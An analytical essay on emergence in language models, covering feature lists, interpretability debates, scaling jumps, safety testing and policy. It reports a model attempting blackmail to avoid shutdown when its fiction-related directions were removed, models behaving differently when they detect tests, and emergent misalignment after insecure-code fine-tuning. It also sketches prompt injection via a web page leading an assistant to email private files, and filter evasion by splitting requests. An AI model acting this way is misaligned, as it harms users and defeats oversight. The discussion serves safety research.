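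Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note by one of Anthropic's founders, describes a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over", and calls the idea vague and highly speculative. To support a real guarantee, the argument would need three premises:

1. The list contains every feature of the model.
2. Any computation that leads to deception uses at least one feature that a reviewer would recognize as dangerous.
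3. The list contains no such feature.

Completeness is already hard because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Researchers therefore have to search for these combinations, without knowing how many there are, instead of listing the features by going through the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that there could be a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, reports that the company's researchers found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

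### Harmless features that combine

Interactions would be a problem even if the list were complete. Suppose a model has one feature that is active when the user can't check an answer, and another that is active when an honest answer would disappoint the user. Both have good uses. The model might use one to decide when to add a warning and the other to choose a gentler tone. Let x and y be 1 when these features are active and 0 when they aren't, and suppose the log-odds of a false answer are

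−6 + 8xy.

The model gives a false answer about 0.25% of the time when neither feature or only one is active, and 88% of the time when both are. A reviewer who examined the features one at a time would find no effect on honesty.

Researchers could check pairs of features instead of single features, but a list of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs. Most pairs probably don't interact, and researchers could use the network's weights to narrow the search. But they would then be certifying the model by its circuits, with the list only as a starting point.

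Relying on the list alone requires something like the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that everything a model computes with is a direction in its activations and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand on its own. There is good evidence that many features are like this. For example, researchers can flip a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board by adding a single direction. But such successes, however many, don't show that the model computes with nothing else. A model could use internal variables that mean nothing outside a particular computation, such as a count of the steps it has completed. It could also pursue a goal without representing it anywhere. A chess program may sacrifice a piece because a search through thousands of continuations scored the move highest, and no single part of the program contains the reason. If a model came to deceive people in a similar way,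 there might be no "deception" feature to find.

A useful model will have many features that look dangerous. It can't summarize a crime novel without representing lies and threats, so a reviewer who rejected every model with such features would reject all the good ones. A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how little the presence of a feature may reveal about what a model will do. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had the model play an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. As it read the emails, directions linked to "leverage" and "blackmail" became active, and so did directions linked to "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake",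 "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13.

The model had directions for blackmail even when it behaved well, and removing its directions for fiction made it behave worse. Yet a reviewer with a list of these directions would probably flag "blackmail" and approve "fictional". To measure an interaction effect, the researchers would also have had to remove the blackmail directions, both alone and together with the fiction directions. The model still refused in most runs after the fiction directions were removed, so recognizing a test was not its only reason for behaving well.

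### A new model needs a new list

Because of scale emergence, a description that is complete for one model can be incomplete for a larger one. For example, a complete description of a one-layer transformer includes no induction heads, so someone who reused it for a two-layer model would miss that model's ability to continue repeated sequences.

How much of a list carries over depends on what Olah calls universality, the tendency of different networks to learn the same features and circuits. Many features recur in image networks. Researchers could build up a catalog like the periodic table if universality held completely, but if it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, in the words of an earlier article Olah quotes, "hope they stop changing every year". Even a large overlap may not be enough for a safety guarantee, because a model with a billion features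 would still have a million new ones if 99.9% were familiar.

A list can also go out of date when the model's size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues found that small transformers of the same size learned different grammatical rules depending on the random seed, so even retraining the same model could require a new list. If a new ability appears abruptly, developers get less warning that the old list no longer applies. They can avoid relying on old lists by making a new one for every model, if they have the resources, but interactions would remain a problem even for a single model that never changed.

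### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a broader case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They want researchers to study models from the top down and put fewer resources into tracing neurons and circuits. Each of their seven main premises rests on interacting parts, the field's track record or scaling.

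1. AI models are complex systems, with countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components (interacting parts). This is a fair description of a large network, but it doesn't tell us how many of the connections matter for a particular behavior. The induction circuit depends on only a few heads, whereas the addition circuits that Baeumel and colleagues found include most of the neurons in a layer.

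2. Complex systems have properties that a smaller number of the same components would lack, so scientists study them at a higher level (interacting parts and scaling). This premise runs the two senses of emergence together. According to the article, emergent properties "spontaneously appear at a certain level of complexity", and the next sentence restates this as "the whole is more than the sum of its parts". But the first statement compares large systems with small ones, while the second compares one system with its own components. Studying a system at a higher level is often sensible, but it doesn't make the lower level useless. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, yet their models are based on the physics of fluids.

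3. People often can't explain their own decisions, so nobody should expect a step-by-step account of a similarly complex model (interacting parts, by analogy). The trouble people have is with introspection, and interpretability researchers don't have to rely on what a model reports about itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, but researchers could still trace the paths it used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers can measure and change any part of a network exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, however, that it is an assumption that models reason in ways people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and accept that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without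 it.

4. An explanation short enough to understand would leave out rare cases, which is where many of the risks are (scaling, but only in the sense that the models are very large). The point about rare cases is a serious one for enumerative safety, since a claim that a model will never deceive anyone has to cover them. The point about length is weaker. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph, but nobody needs to. Engineers work on operating systems that they could never hold in mind as a whole. Olah hopes that features will turn out to be organized in families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. Researchers could then understand a model as they understand a large database, by knowing how its entries are arranged.

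5. Models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, so the organization among components matters more than the components in isolation (interacting parts). But if a model does well without a layer, the layer may have done little, or other layers may be able to do the same job. Researchers can tell these cases apart by removing layers together as well as separately. So this is a reason to study parts in combination, which circuit research already tries to do.

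6. More than a decade of work has produced almost no returns (track record). This premise doesn't depend on either sense of emergence, and it is the strongest of the seven. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In another case, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. On the other hand, some of the failures on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list belong to saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input and don't identify any mechanism. Calling the returns "roughly nonexistent" also ignores scientific successes like the induction circuit. There is less to point to in practical safety. Amodei describes an exercise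 in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools.

7. Methods that work on small models might not work on the largest ones (scaling and track record). Hendrycks and Hiscott's example is a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The researchers spent months on a single task, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is evidence that the methods are expensive and their results incomplete. It has no bearing on whether the model's abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. The tracing of sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that researchers can study a production model in this way, though so far only a few answers at a time.

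Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather see more work on representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity that represent a concept such as honesty and then strengthen or suppress them. They report that this has made models more honest and harder to attack. But the approach is closer than it seems to the research they criticize, because a feature in superposition is also a pattern of activity across many neurons. The main difference is that representation engineers begin with a concept, while mechanistic researchers usually begin with the network's parts and try to find out what they do.

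### Building up from the parts

Olah had addressed the argument from complexity two years earlier. He doesn't expect anyone to understand a large model one neuron at a time. He compares neurons and circuits to a computer's basic instructions. Programmers rarely think about those instructions but can go back to them to check a claim about what a program does.

In his experience, researchers who work from the top down are easily misled. Someone who expects an image network to have a dog-head detector may look for one with a probe. The probe may succeed in a layer that doesn't have one yet, because the layer's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog's head very well. A top-down search for honesty or deception carries the same risk.

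Understanding the parts can also reveal where a higher-level rule will fail. Olah's example is the ideal gas law, which works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, an exception that only a finer-grained theory can predict.

Researchers have already made some higher-level findings of this kind. In image networks whose layers split into branches, neurons with similar functions gathered in the same branch. In networks without branches, the connections seemed to follow a similar grouping. But the specialization broke down in later layers. Olah took most of his examples from image networks because superposition had made such structures much harder to find in language models.

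Researchers have also traced strong interactions in several networks, including the induction circuit and the network that adds modulo 113. These results show that interacting parts can sometimes be explained. But both examples are tiny, so we don't know whether anyone could trace all the important interactions in a model the size of Claude.

### Two inferences that fail

A model's parts can sometimes explain an ability that appears suddenly with scale, so the suddenness alone doesn't show that they can't. For example, transformers can form the induction circuit with two layers but not with one, because an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer.

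This change may be visible on a published scaling curve. Olah points to a bump in a loss curve from the original scaling laws paper, at about 10^−5 petaflop/s-days of compute, or roughly 9 × 10^14 FLOP. According to the paper's caption, the transition from one-layer to two-layer networks occurs there, and Olah thinks induction heads are the likely cause of the bump. If so, the network's parts explain an irregularity that the scaling law doesn't predict.

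Hendrycks and Hiscott come close to this inference when they go from saying that properties appear at a certain level of complexity to saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. But they don't mention jumps on scaling curves, and most of their case doesn't depend on that passage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a similar observation, that networks have emergent phenomena that are not apparent from the low-level facts alone. But they reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that researchers can explain those phenomena by finding the right internal variables.

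Even if the jumps are metric artifacts, it doesn't follow that the parts are enough to explain a model, as the reverse argument claims. Four models of increasing size might use an induction circuit to copy sequences of ten tokens, getting each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. If errors are independent, their exact-match scores are 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90%. Scoring each token separately removes the jump, so it is a metric artifact. But in all four models the copying depends on how the previous-token head and the induction heads interact, so describing each head separately would not explain it.

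A smooth curve doesn't guarantee that the internal changes were gradual. In one of the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, features jumped between arrangements during training, and the loss dropped each time. The paper suggests that the smooth loss curves of larger models may consist of many small jumps like these.

Stanford's press account of the paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo comes closest to stating this second inference. It used the phrase "sum of their parts", but the paper itself made no claim about whether a model's parts interact.

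### Emergent in the sense of undesigned

Amodei uses "emergent" much as the report by Bommasani and colleagues did. He writes that the internal mechanisms of AI systems are "emergent" rather than directly designed, and compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener provides soil, light and a trellis but doesn't decide where each branch will go. But elsewhere in the same essay, he writes of "unexpected emergent behaviors", meaning behaviors that people failed to predict.

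A mechanism can be undesigned without being surprising. Nobody designs induction heads, but they form in transformers of many sizes, and researchers who know this can look for them. We also can't infer from the absence of a design whether the parts interact strongly or whether a smaller model would lack the ability.

Because a model's mechanisms are emergent, developers have no blueprint to consult and have to investigate the model after training it. Amodei sees this as a reason to invest in interpretability. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that could reliably diagnose a model's problems, and in 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that MRI scans show blood flow in regions of the brain and can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so the comparison supports their top-down approach better than his. Amodei and his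 critics agree that the mechanisms are emergent but disagree about whether people can understand them in detail.

### A structure that spans the model

Gurnee and colleagues' work bears on the objection that people who study components will miss how the whole system is organized. They describe a structure that spans more than half the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare it with global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

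Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations h at layer ℓ would affect the last layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here t is the token position where the change happens, and t′ is the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects that occur in only one context.

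Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Still, the model's flexible reasoning seems to depend on them. When the researchers removed the most active ones across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to near zero, while scores on MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta" when asked about the currency before the euro, but it kept writing in Spanish when it had to continue the passage.

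Gurnee and colleagues then looked for the parts that carry this information, and picked out the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that pass these directions on most strongly and faithfully. They added a concept's direction to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with those heads and 9% of the time without them. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

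These results count against the claim that research on a model's internals can't find system-level organization. They are weaker support for working from the bottom up, because the researchers began with a function, the ability to put something into words, and a theory that gave them a reason to look for it. They examined neurons and heads only later. This is close to the order Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, but the researchers then added detailed checks that Hendrycks and Hiscott think are often unnecessary.

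Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the work and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He found the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming, but thought some of the results might have other explanations or might not hold in other models. He was also not convinced of some details of the memory's structure, including the special role of the attention heads, which matters most for the argument about components.

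Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, emphasize that the structure appears even though neither the architecture nor the training was explicitly designed to produce it. This makes it emergent in Amodei's sense. We don't know whether it is also an example of scale emergence. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large, finished models and say they don't know whether the structure "appears gradually or abruptly, or how it scales with model size".

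The lens also doesn't provide the kind of list that enumerative safety needs. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not that eight is the number of legs a spider has, and it has directions only for single-token concepts. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it as one tool among several for auditing models, and say explicitly that they don't claim monitoring these directions would be enough. The model can do many routine tasks without them, and a harmful behavior that training had reinforced often enough might not need them either.

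## How the two senses are confused in safety and policy arguments

On 8 May 2023, ten days after Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo posted their paper on metrics, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published an article about it by Katharine Miller, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. The article's first line attributes to the researchers the claim that language models are "not greater than the sum of their parts". A later heading, "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", refers to AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

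The paper showed that some jumps disappear when researchers score the same outputs differently. The article's conclusions from this result, one about the inside of models and one about the future, would both need evidence that the paper did not contain.

### Two steps beyond the metrics

Schaeffer was more careful, telling Miller only that "we don't have evidence" of a whole greater than its parts. He may have meant that a larger model is just a better version of a smaller one, but most readers will take the phrase to be about parts working together. The study could not have found evidence on that question because the researchers never removed or altered any part of a language model.

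To support the article's first line, researchers would have to ablate a model's parts separately and together, for many behaviors, and find interaction effects close to zero on a well-justified scale. By 2023, researchers had already described the induction circuit, which is evidence against that line for at least one behavior.

The claim about AGI requires a forecast made before the large model exists. The forecaster has to choose a smooth measure that tracks the ability, fit its trend on smaller models, and know roughly how large the next model will be and how people will use it. Schaeffer and his co-authors chose their measures after others had reported the jumps. CSET calls it a significant unresolved question whether such measures can predict performance at untested scales. There is no agreed measure of AGI to extrapolate.

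CSET describes a mixed forecasting record. In competitions that Steinhardt ran, researchers in 2021 dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks a year later, but forecasts made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate.

Neither of the article's conclusions supports the other. Muşat and colleagues derived a formula for how long an induction head takes to form, so an ability can depend on interacting parts and still be predictable. Conversely, the models Gu and colleagues studied began to memorize biographies only above a critical size. A developer who saw only the smaller models' scores would have had no warning of this, even if each fact was stored separately.

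### "Emergent capabilities" in an open letter and in Congress

Miller presented the paper as an answer to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 and that has since collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described this as stepping back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

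The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" warns of a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", but it doesn't define emergent capabilities or cite a source for them. "Ever-larger" and "unpredictable" suggest scale emergence, while "black-box" suggests behavior that nobody can trace to a model's parts. The letter also says that not even the creators of AI systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. Predicting a model's abilities and understanding them are separate problems, and a better forecast wouldn't explain how the model's parts produce those abilities.

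The two readings also call for different policies. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 makes sense as a response to abilities that only larger models have. It does nothing about behavior that comes from interacting parts in GPT-4 itself, which was already in use. Elsewhere in the letter, the signers addressed that problem by asking for research to make existing systems more interpretable and robust.

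Miller suggested that the paper on metrics could perhaps resolve the worry about unpredictable larger models. Even if it did, the request for interpretable systems would still apply, as would the signers' concerns about propaganda and jobs, which don't depend on either sense of emergence.

That December, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its new AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). According to CSET, the committee wrote that the work of Wei and colleagues had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in the paper by Schaeffer and his co-authors.

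If the committee did mean that work, "debunked" is too strong. Wei and colleagues' definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and rescoring doesn't change how many whole answers each model got right. CSET compares this to a professional basketball player, who has abilities he lacked at age five even though he gained them through many small improvements. Wei and colleagues had also warned about exact match. The critics did weaken the further claim that the abilities appear abruptly and that nobody could have predicted them.

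A statistical analysis of scores also can't debunk emergence in the parts-and-whole sense. CSET's explainer usefully separates emergence in complex systems from sudden improvement with scale, but it too is confused in places. It counts every ability of a neural network as emergent because nobody designed those abilities, whether or not they depend on interacting parts. It also gives three-digit addition as its example of a successful rescoring, but Schaeffer and his co-authors did not rescore that task.

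### A dangerous ability between two tests

In February 2022, before the dispute over metrics began, Ganguli and colleagues argued that scale emergence could pose a safety risk. The jumps they cited were harmless, but they warned that a harmful ability could appear in the same way, absent from every smaller model and hard to anticipate.

The argument depends on timing, because developers can test only models they have already trained. If an ability rises from negligible to usable within a narrow range of scale, one model may be below that range and the next above it. The developer then discovers the ability after training the new model, and possibly after releasing it.

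Testing can also take a long time. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. In a RAND Corporation experiment, groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring such plans. The models of the time didn't seem to help. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a continuous measure to predict when a future model would help.

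A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a sudden rise in danger if the harm requires completing a whole task. Suppose that an attack on a computer network takes 30 steps, that one failure ruins it, and that the steps fail independently. Three models of increasing size complete each step with probability 0.85, 0.95 and 0.98. Their loss per step falls smoothly, from 0.16 to 0.05 to 0.02, but their chances of completing the attack are 0.8%, 21% and 55%. A completed attack does the same harm whether or not the jump is an artifact of the metric. The loss per step is useful here only if someone uses it to forecast completed attacks.

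Even the smallest of these models could be dangerous. In 100 test runs, it would have a 46% chance of failing every time, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacked the ability. Yet an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts without getting caught would almost certainly succeed at least once. So the level at which an ability becomes usable depends partly on the consequences of a failed attempt.

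None of this shows that dangerous jumps are common. Ganguli and colleagues relied only on their own experience, in which abrupt jumps occurred on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

They also saw a risk in how smoothly average loss improves with scale. When developers can predict that improvement, a larger model is a less risky investment, so they have more reason to build it even though they can't list what it will be able to do.

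A harmful ability can grow smoothly and still surprise everyone because nobody thought to measure it. As a demonstration, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, though they think nobody should use such models for this task. Accuracy rose with size to 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an existing risk score. Racial bias also grew, and a developer who tested only grammar and arithmetic would have missed both trends. Among people who did not reoffend, the largest model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones when the prompt mentioned race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

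### Components that are safe only separately

The safety argument from compositional emergence is about a system that already exists. If the system's behavior depends on how its parts interact, checking each part separately can't show that the whole is safe. This makes enumerative safety difficult for a model's features, and the same reasoning applies to the software around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with content processing, web access and other components.

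Suppose an assistant can read web pages and send email. With only web access it cannot send anything out, and with only email it never reads a stranger's web page. With both, instructions hidden in a page cause it to send private files to an attacker in 5% of tests. The interaction effect on the leak rate is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 percentage points, and an evaluator who tested the tools separately would find no leaks.

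Individually harmless requests can also combine into a harmful result over a conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps. A filter that checks each step separately may flag none of them. Interactions can also hurt performance. Stanford HAI reported in June 2026 that two AI models working together on coding tasks did worse than one alone.

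Developers have to test safeguards together because the error rate of each one doesn't show how often they all fail at once. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of harmful outputs, the pair misses 1% when their mistakes are independent, but 10% when both miss the same outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes layers of safeguards as a way to make any system more robust, but it cites evidence that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

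Better forecasts of ability don't solve the problem of predicting how a model will behave with a particular combination of tools. A developer might correctly predict that the next model will complete 62% of a set of tasks and still not know what it will do with both web access and email. Two models with that score could also respond differently to the same combination of tools. This uncertainty would remain even if nobody trained a larger model.

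Even when testing the parts of a system is not enough, it may still be possible to certify the system. Engineers routinely certify machines whose parts interact, by testing the parts in combination and then testing the whole machine. For an assistant with ten tools, a developer could automatically test all 45 pairs and all 1,024 possible sets of tools, though not every input to every set. These numbers are far more manageable than the 450 trillion pairs in a list of 30 million features.

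### Which remedy fits which argument

| Problem | What helps | What does not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability becomes usable between two tests | Forecasts of whole-task success, frequent tests, safety margins | A complete description of the current model's parts |
| Components that are safe separately cause harm together | Joint ablations, tests of components in combination, tests of the whole system | An accurate forecast of the next model's scores |
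| Nobody thought to test for an ability | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behavior), searches across many prompts | A smooth curve for the abilities that developers already measure |

Forecasts, frequent tests and safety margins depend on one another. Suppose the loss per step halves between one test and the next, and the steps of a dangerous task succeed independently. If P is the current chance of completing the task, the chance at the next test is

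P_next = √P,

however many steps the task has. A developer who must not let the chance exceed 20% therefore has to act when it reaches 4%. With an extra test halfway through each interval, so that the loss falls by a factor of √2 each time, the developer could wait until about 10%.

The tests also need enough attempts to detect the warning level. If a model's true success rate is 4%, it will fail all 25 of 25 attempts 36% of the time, but all 100 of 100 attempts less than 2% of the time.

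This rule fails if the loss on the task doesn't decline smoothly. It would have given no warning in the biography experiment, where the loss itself had a threshold. A margin therefore has to allow for forecast errors as well as the time between tests.

Testing on a fixed schedule adds another source of error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of software tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If the doubling time fell to four months, a developer who tested every seven months and expected the length to double would find it had more than tripled.

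*International AI Safety Report 2026* lists system safety analysis as a method for addressing harm from interacting components. Analysts look for dangers in how components, people and surroundings affect one another. In one version, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the harm they want to prevent, map what controls each part of the system, and ask when a control action, or the lack of one, could lead to that harm. They can then focus on the dangerous combinations without trying every possible one.

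Interpretability research can help with both problems, but researchers have to use it differently for each. Ganguli and colleagues proposed using it to learn why abilities jump and whether the jumps have early signs, which requires comparing models of different sizes. To find out whether two parts of a deployed model are dangerous together, researchers have to intervene on that model.

### What official assessments and company frameworks offer

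The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge" and disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are. It lists forecasting as one of several methods for identifying risks, alongside threat modeling and expert consultation.

In their unusual example of an emergent capability, models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually with scale. Size still mattered, because Wei and colleagues had found that this kind of prompting helps only large models. But changing the prompt can produce the jump in a finished model, so a test at the end of training may miss it.

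Developers therefore need to repeat their tests when they change the prompts, the tools or the amount of computation a model may use to answer. This matters more now that a growing share of progress comes from training after the main run and from computation during use. The same trend weakens rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks include conditional measures, such as restricting access to a model if it reaches a specified capability level. A company can keep such a commitment without a long-range forecast, but only if its tests detect the capability in time.

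The companies define their thresholds differently, and there is still little evidence of how well their measures work in practice. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its real success rate may be well above a measured 4%, in which case the margin will be too small.

A threshold for a single capability doesn't cover harm from components that are dangerous only in combination. Some frameworks refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A safety case could address both sudden abilities and dangerous combinations, but it would need one set of tests to show that the developer will notice a new ability early enough and another to show that the components are safe together.

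### "Emergent misalignment"

Since 2025, safety researchers have also used "emergent" for broad misbehavior that follows narrow fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by giving harmful advice or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The broader misbehavior did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

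Researchers have since used the name for misalignment from other kinds of training. Berti and colleagues cite a paper on "natural emergent misalignment" from reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without doing the task as intended.

"Emergent" here means that training on one thing had a broad effect that nobody intended. The basic comparison is between a model before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show that smaller models are immune. In fact, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters.

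*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, identifies part of the internal cause. The researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found several features associated with badly behaved characters. Strengthening the most influential one, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehavior in a fine-tuned model.

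The same feature can influence both flawed code and unrelated answers, which explains how one could affect the other. But the influence of a single feature isn't evidence of compositional emergence. To test for that, researchers would have to suppress the feature and other parts of the model, separately and together, and check whether the effects add up. Whatever the result, developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow task should test its behavior well beyond that task.
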